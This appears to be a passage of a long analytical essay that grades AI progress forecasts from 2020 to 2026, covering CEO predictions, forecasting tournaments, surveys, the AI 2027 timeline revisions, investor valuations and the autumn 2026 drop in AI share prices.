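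The second clause, about output, is harder to defend. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could compare recent adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose less because colleagues had to review the extra code. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions.

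Suppose a change to a program takes five hours to write and five to review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the change takes six hours instead of ten, so writing five times faster raises overall output by only two-thirds. If the review then takes an hour longer, the gain falls to about 43%. Producing 43% more software would still change a company materially, but in 2025 few companies outside the software industry had agents that could do even this much.

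The essay's boldest statement is that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This is a claim about what OpenAI knew, and it gives no date by which AGI would be built. Minsky's remark that he had written two books on building an intelligent machine gave no date either.

### Forecasts that came true

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, counted one success among the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026. It marked Musk, Amodei and Altman wrong, along with Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists. The 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders are, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions and gives the same grade to a forecast that came true months late as to one that was plainly false. Two AI models check the site's verdicts, and one of them, Grok, is made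 by Musk's company.

The site lists one success, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is not a company leader, with predicting that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google's system did so with 35 points. But Yudkowsky had only given this a probability of at least 16%, in a disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave it 8%.

A better example is Altman's forecast, in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out "novel insights". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians checked the proof (The Decoder, May 2026). Altman had named a year and a kind of achievement, and disproving an eighty-year-old conjecture clearly involved new insight. If "likely" meant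 70%, his Brier score for this forecast is 0.09. He had inside knowledge of his company's work, but the leaders whose forecasts failed had the same kind of knowledge about theirs.

### "Any work" against the results of 2026

Several company leaders have predicted, as Herbert Simon did in 1960, that machines will be able to do any kind of work, though the leaders usually mean only work done on a computer. In his March 2025 interview, Amodei expected AI within two to four years that could do "any remote work that humans do", including tasks that take people days, weeks or months. He put his confidence at 70% or 80%, and told the audience that he might be "high on my own supply". Few company leaders have given a number that can be scored. If Amodei meant 75%, his score will be 0.06 if such AI exists by March 2029 and 0.56 if it does not.

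The Remote Labor Index is one of the best available tests of these forecasts, because it uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both an earlier Claude model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

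So in 2026 AI still could not do "any" remote work, and on most projects in the index a client would have been better off with the freelancer. But progress was extremely fast. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in roughly a year, which multiplied the odds of success by 27, from 1:39 to about 0.7:1. Another year at that rate would bring the odds to 19:1, or a score of 95%, in November 2027. If the score instead rose by the same number of percentage points again, it would reach 80%.

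A projection from two results is very weak evidence, and driverless-car makers' difficulties suggest that the last few per cent may take longest. Even 95% would not fulfil Musk's forecast that AI would be *better* than people at everything digital by the end of 2027, because the AI would still do worse than a professional on one project in twenty. Still, the 2026 result makes this second forecast much less far-fetched than his first looked in October 2025.

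AI's abilities were also very uneven. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which mathematicians had worked on for generations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its research. The models tended to settle for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered.

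This kind of unevenness also makes Amodei's other forecast for 2025 hard to judge. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus quotes Amodei as telling the *Financial Times* that AI would be able to do what a PhD student or early-career professional can do in 2025. AI could already answer many of the exam questions a PhD student can, but it could not do most of a PhD student's job.

### What a date is worth

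Investors have an obvious reason to care about dates, since money that arrives later is worth less today. To find out how much less, they discount it by a yearly rate that reflects what they could earn elsewhere and how risky the investment is. A prize of V dollars that arrives in t years, at a discount rate of r, has a present value of

V ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 15%, a company that would be worth $1 trillion on the day it built AGI is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.15⁵, or about $497 billion, today if AGI is five years away, and $61 billion if it is twenty years away. An executive who persuades investors to expect AGI in five years instead of twenty therefore makes the company eight times as valuable without changing its products.

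| Years until the prize | Value at 5% | Value at 15% | Value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $907 billion | $756 billion | $592 billion |
| 5 | $784 billion | $497 billion | $269 billion |
| 10 | $614 billion | $247 billion | $73 billion |
| 20 | $377 billion | $61 billion | $5 billion |

The date of AGI matters most to investors who use high discount rates, as backers of young companies usually do. At a 5% rate, moving AGI from twenty years away to five only about doubles the present value of its payoff.

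These figures assume that the company is certain to win the prize. An investor who thinks it has a 10% chance of building AGI first, in five years, should pay only about $50 billion, a tenth of $497 billion. That is less than a guaranteed prize in twenty years would be worth today. Investors also have to guess how much of the profit would go to competitors, customers or governments, so the date is only one of several uncertain numbers in the calculation.

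At a 15% discount rate, a one-year delay costs a shareholder about 13% of the investment's value, but it can bankrupt a company that has ordered computers in advance. Suppose a company's revenue triples every year and it agrees to pay $100 billion for computing in a year when it expects to earn $120 billion. If its growth runs one year late, it earns $40 billion and can't pay. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy far more computing power if AGI was so close. Amodei answered that being wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company. In the same interview he said that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That error is small compared with those in past AI forecasts, but it is large enough to cause the bankruptcy he described.

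### Did the forecasts bring in the money?

Some fundraising documents contain AGI forecasts. In a 2023 presentation to investors that the news site TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This gave investors a reason to invest immediately. Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic that autumn, but they also sold it computing power, so they would get some of their money back as revenue whether or not the forecast was right.

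OpenAI used the prospect of AGI partly to warn investors, advising them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Microsoft, its largest early backer, evidently took the possibility seriously enough to negotiate protection in case AGI arrived early. The companies' original agreement would have ended Microsoft's rights to new OpenAI technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI. A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel to confirm any such declaration and let Microsoft keep its rights until 2032 even if AGI came first.

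Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is the clearest case of an investor who acted on such forecasts. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people would exist within ten years. The following March, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. But Son had already made his own forecast, so Altman's may have done little to persuade him.

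Share prices are a better test, because many investors react at once. In August 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had taken over xAI that February, published its first results since selling shares to the public. According to *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots* (Gerut, 2026), Musk announced a target of $1 trillion in revenue, but the shares fell because of how much the company was spending. Ten days later Fortune (2026) reported his projection that 10 gigawatts of AI computing could earn $300 billion to $500 billion a year. SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts, which at the same rate should earn $42 billion to $70 billion a year, so shareholders could check the forecast long before the company reached 10 gigawatts.

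In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost 17% of its value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. They were worried about Nvidia's sales rather than the date of AGI, which cheaper AI should, if anything, bring closer.

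Interest rates give another clue to whether investors expect AGI soon. If people expected AI to make them much richer in a few years, or to kill them, they would see less point in saving now, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. In a common economic model, the interest rate after inflation roughly equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect. With impatience of 1%, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term rates were far too low for markets to be expecting such a change soon. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term rates typically fell when companies released major models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth was near, rates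 should have risen. Bond investors can be wrong, though, and they are not the same people who fund AI companies.

Investors may instead have been paying for revenue. While raising money in 2024, OpenAI told potential investors that it expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, according to documents that the *New York Times* reviewed. The forecast sounded optimistic, but actual revenue was higher, at about $13 billion.

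Anthropic's valuations can help separate the two explanations, because a company's value is its revenue multiplied by what investors will pay for each dollar of it. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current monthly rate.

| Funding round | Valuation | Annualised revenue, at or shortly before the round | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | About $1 billion | About $60 |
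| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | $37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |

The price investors paid for each dollar of revenue fell by more than half over time, so revenue growth accounts for the entire rise in value. If investors had mainly been responding to nearer dates for AGI, that price should have risen. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, likewise links Anthropic's success to the businesses that chose its models over OpenAI's.

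But $27 per dollar of revenue is still a very high price. To earn 15% a year for five years, those who bought at $380 billion would need Anthropic to be worth about $764 billion. If investors by then will pay only $5 per dollar of revenue, the company would need revenue of some $153 billion, eleven times the level of February 2026. Those buyers were relying on a bold forecast of sales, not of AGI. The earliest investors had no sales to go by. Amodei told Kahn that when Anthropic started, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money." Forecasts about the technology probably mattered most in those first years, and revenue mattered more as it grew.

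### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Company leaders' forecasts were growing bolder when AI shares began to fall. Musk made his prediction about all digital work on 31 August 2026. In an interview published the next day, Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but "Now I think it may happen." If such forecasts drove share prices, AI shares should have risen that autumn instead of falling.

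*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index weighted heavily towards technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November to 24,315. That was about 12% below its October record. Chip companies did worse, with the main index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (Xinhua, December 2026).

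According to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026), tech stocks fell that month because investors doubted that AI companies could finance their plans and that the spending would pay off, and thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow the building of data centres. Altman had expressed a similar doubt in his interview. He said he was not worried about OpenAI's plans, but added, "I am worried about the world's compute buildout plans." A critic whom Marcus quotes put OpenAI's commitments to buy computing at $750 billion through 2030.

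On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). The simplest version of the revenue explanation, that current revenue was the problem, therefore fails too. But Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending on AI, so it can last only as long as they can pay. Investors pay for the revenue they expect, and that autumn they expected less of it, or were less sure that it would come.

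Shareholders bore the loss, including the many people who own technology shares through pension and index funds. Someone who put $10,000 into a fund tracking the Nasdaq at its October record had about $8,750 on 4 December. The same sum put into chip shares at the start of October was worth about $7,500 by the end of November. People who had bought such a Nasdaq fund at the beginning of 2023 had still more than doubled their money. Executives with large holdings lost more in dollars than almost anyone, but they lost it as shareholders. Reuters did not list a missed date for AGI among the causes of the fall in prices.

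## Forecasts that proved too slow, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers and forecasters outside the AI companies mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, especially in language and mathematics. Company leaders tended to err in the other direction, and most of the dates they gave for AGI were too early.

### Language models in 2022 and 2023

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict how well AI would do on two tests a year later. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects. MATH has problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The contestants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI progress, gives their predictions and the results:

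| Test | Best score at the test's launch | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did, and he believed that most of his colleagues were more cautious than he was. His 2022 forecasts for July 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to his median.

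ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised many people who had thought about AI for decades. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected to wait "hundreds of years" for anything remotely like a human mind, and said that the progress had caught him completely off guard. Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million, but the next year Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

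### What two tournaments found

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and offered prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used those 69 questions to test the forecasts for bias. Each forecast assigned probabilities across a range of possible values. If such forecasts are unbiased and each range is split into ten equally probable parts, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each part.

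Across all the questions, the true values passed this test. But they tended to fall high in the range on questions about benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do, and low on questions about computing power or the number of research papers. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve and overestimated some of the activity around it. The evidence for the overestimation is weaker, as Prieto acknowledges. The computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on when conferences are held.

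The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the 2022 tournament that included the question about training costs. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. On AI the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

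| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore have come from general optimism about technology.

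Individual forecasters also did worse than a formula that simply extended the current trend. The formula was hard to beat because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or events that were unlikely to happen.

### Five milestones in three months

Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. She asked them when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, and put the same questions to a new sample in the summer of 2022. Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. The 2016 respondents had set the date too early for six milestones and too late for six, as one would hope from an unbiased group. The 2022 respondents had set it too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached.

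| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
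| Prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The last date is when the OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, three years after Alexander's essay. For poker and the Python programs, the 2022 respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done, perhaps because they assumed that nobody would ask about a milestone that had already been reached. That doesn't explain their forecasts for five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT reached those three months after the survey closed.

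Alexander suggests that many respondents had no worked-out view and picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. If so, people surveyed six years later should give dates about six years further out. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later between the surveys, halfway between a six-year shift and no shift. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016, researchers expected machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but every *occupation* only by 2138.

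Researchers' forecasts moved earlier after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. The median date for full automation of every occupation was still as late as 2116.

In 2024, Grace's team surveyed another 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Among other things, the team asked when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The median researcher did not expect this until about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium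 problem about the equations of fluid flow, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The panel's first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported in November 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying.

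| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics problems | 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panellists) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
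| AI solves a Millennium problem or helps substantially | 10% chance by 2027, 60% by 2040 (median expert) | September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts are from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most of the results are from Todd. The second row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This measure rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. The 10% forecast in the last row has a Brier score of 0.81. The panel disagreed widely on that question, and a quarter of the experts had given AI at least an even chance by 2030.

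The panel forecast scores on a somewhat different version of FrontierMath from the one on which AI reached 94%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the test's hardest section, says that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, no model could have scored more than 58% on the old version, so part of the jump to 94% may come from the update. But AI had already scored about 40% on the uncorrected problems at the end of 2025, more than Todd, himself a panellist and more optimistic than most, had expected for the end of 2026.

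Todd had also expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. There is still a gap. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's survey of AI's role in discovery, puts the best score on FrontierMath's hardest section near 90%. On a separate list of 49 open problems, AI alone had solved five by the autumn of 2026, and people working with AI had solved another five. One of those ten was among the three that their proposers had rated in advance as potential breakthroughs.

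### Todd's comparison and the choice of questions

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compared what different groups had expected of AI with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. He wrote that people would have done "pretty well" if they had allowed six to 18 months for whatever the leaders promised within six.

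Todd has an interest in the answer, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he also graded his own forecasts. On the LEAP questions he discusses, three results fell inside his ranges and two were well above them. His figures agree with other records. Epoch AI also puts the FrontierMath score at about 40% at the end of 2025, and superforecasters did worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament.

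Todd's choice of questions favours fast forecasts, largely regardless of his opinions, because a forecast for 2030 can prove too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted score but cannot prove too fast until 2030. Suppose a panel predicts ten scores for 2030, of which five will turn out too low and five too high. If AI has passed three of the low ones by 2026, a grader that year will find three forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast. Several of Todd's best examples had not yet come due. One of his own forecasts, that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, may still prove too high.

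The results also depend on what the questions are about. Much of Todd's evidence comes from benchmarks, the one category in which Prieto found that forecasters were clearly too slow. AI Forecast Ledger is at the other extreme: it covers five of the most prominent public claims, one of which proved correct. Neither collection is a fair sample of everything people predicted.

Todd's rule for company leaders fits Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic quite well, but it is too lenient when applied to Musk. In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person within 20 months. The rule triples that period, extending it to April 2029, so by this standard his forecast has not failed yet.

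Even so, the largest errors are still errors. When AI reaches a score in 2026 that the median expert expected after 2030, that forecast was too slow, however other forecasts turn out. A fairer measure of how common such errors are would use questions that all had the same resolution date.

### The forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people, mostly young professionals interested in AI, for their forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI graded the median forecasts.

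| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
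| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too slow on two and too fast on one. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later could base their forecasts on the higher score.

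Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted the 2025 results about as well as the half who expected this to take longer. Accurately predicting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right. In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no connection with their views on long-term risks.

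Revenue was almost double the median forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, 60% for computer attacks, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gave the forecasts Brier scores of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.49.

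The wider economy changed much less than the benchmark scores. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and he found none. Anyone who inferred mass unemployment from the scores would have been badly wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scores can mislead partly because the software tasks in METR's tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. The LEAP panel also expected little change in entry-level hiring, one of the first places where job losses might appear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the largest technology companies would keep hiring about as few people with a year's experience or less as they do now.

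### How the sceptics did

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept one of the longest records of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and he has graded it every January since. Many entries say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are real commitments, but only fast progress can prove them wrong.

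Brooks's caution about self-driving cars held up far better than the carmakers' promises. He also expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to appear between 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as fulfilling that prediction. That was generous, since language models are deep learning, but he was right that something would dominate the field in those years. His prediction that no robot would seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048 is still unresolved.

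Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The title gives no date or test, so it can't be graded strictly, but it was a poor guide to the next four years. His worst call was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed in 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If he meant it had a 5% chance of coming true, his Brier score is 0.90.

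Marcus was right, though, to reject Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also set ten challenges for AI. Marcus says ordinary people could do some of them, but others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, are possible only for exceptional people. The challenges run to the end of 2027 and are much easier to grade than most claims from either side.

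Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, attacks the AI industry mainly on financial grounds. In a talk in November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, compared this with the companies' accounts:

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026 |
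|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Zitron was describing the present as well as the future, and what he said about the present was false at the time, since all three companies' revenues grew by at least 14% in 2024. What he said about the future could still be defended on the grounds that a dying company may take a long time to die. His evidence about Meta was an outside estimate that Facebook's visitors had fallen. Luu considers that estimate too inaccurate to show anything, and Meta's own figures show no such lasting fall.

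The sceptics' doubts about specific claims with close deadlines held up better than their general claims that progress was ending.

### "AI 2027" and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might develop from mid-2025. In its scenario, an American company automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included Scott Alexander, who had graded Grace's surveys, and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

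The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think that the group confidently expected AGI in 2027. That was the group's mode, or single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2029. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten when the scenario came out, Alexander told readers to treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

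The AI Futures Project, the group's own organisation, lists both men's median forecasts over the years in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
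| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's earliest estimate, from 2018, works out at about 2070. Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 partly because he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its forecast of doom. The dates had moved later, but by less than the newspapers suggested, because they compared the old mode with a new median.

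The later dates came partly from a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, also checked the story against events. They estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the speed they had described. At that pace,

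months needed = months in the story ÷ 0.65

In the story, published in April 2025, programming is automated about 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives after about 32. At 0.65 times that pace, they would take 32 and 49 months, which means late 2027 and mid-2029.

Some predictions were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, and the forecast was $18 billion. Others were too fast, such as a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. How accurate the forecast was also depends on which version is graded. METR's measure of task length rose 4% faster than the group had intended its model to predict, but only 66% as fast as in an erroneous graph the group had published.

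By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. The largest company was earning far more than the scenario's $38 billion a year, and Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion by September. But China had not merged its AI projects under state control, which the scenario has it doing in mid-2026, and the results of a poll the group used to measure public concern had barely changed.

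In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, because new models could handle longer tasks than expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, another forecaster describes predicting early in 2026 that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of about 24 hours half the time. The best model at the time of the prediction managed about five hours, and a month later a new one managed about 12.

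The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the company five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the fastest of their forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that 4% has a Brier score of 0.92, as bad as almost any of the superforecasters' scores.

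Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecasts also depend heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, whose speed METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times what it was before.

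Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the group has published its old dates next to its new ones, but frequent changes make the record harder to judge. A median date is also a poor basis for scoring, because it is a 50% forecast and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then. Graders will need the full set of probabilities from each revision, which the group has put online.

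### Forecasts still open in December 2026

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, whose forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad proved too slow, thinks AI might be able to take over within six to 12 months. Many others remain sceptical.

Lee (2026) discusses a less careful example in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, grades its own predictions. It counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of its new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so anyone grading it next autumn will have to supply one.

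| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | $225 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies (median) | End of 2026 |
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces the best human researchers (probable) | 2027 |
| Participants in the 2022 tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists: 1% (superforecasters), 9% (experts) | 2030 |
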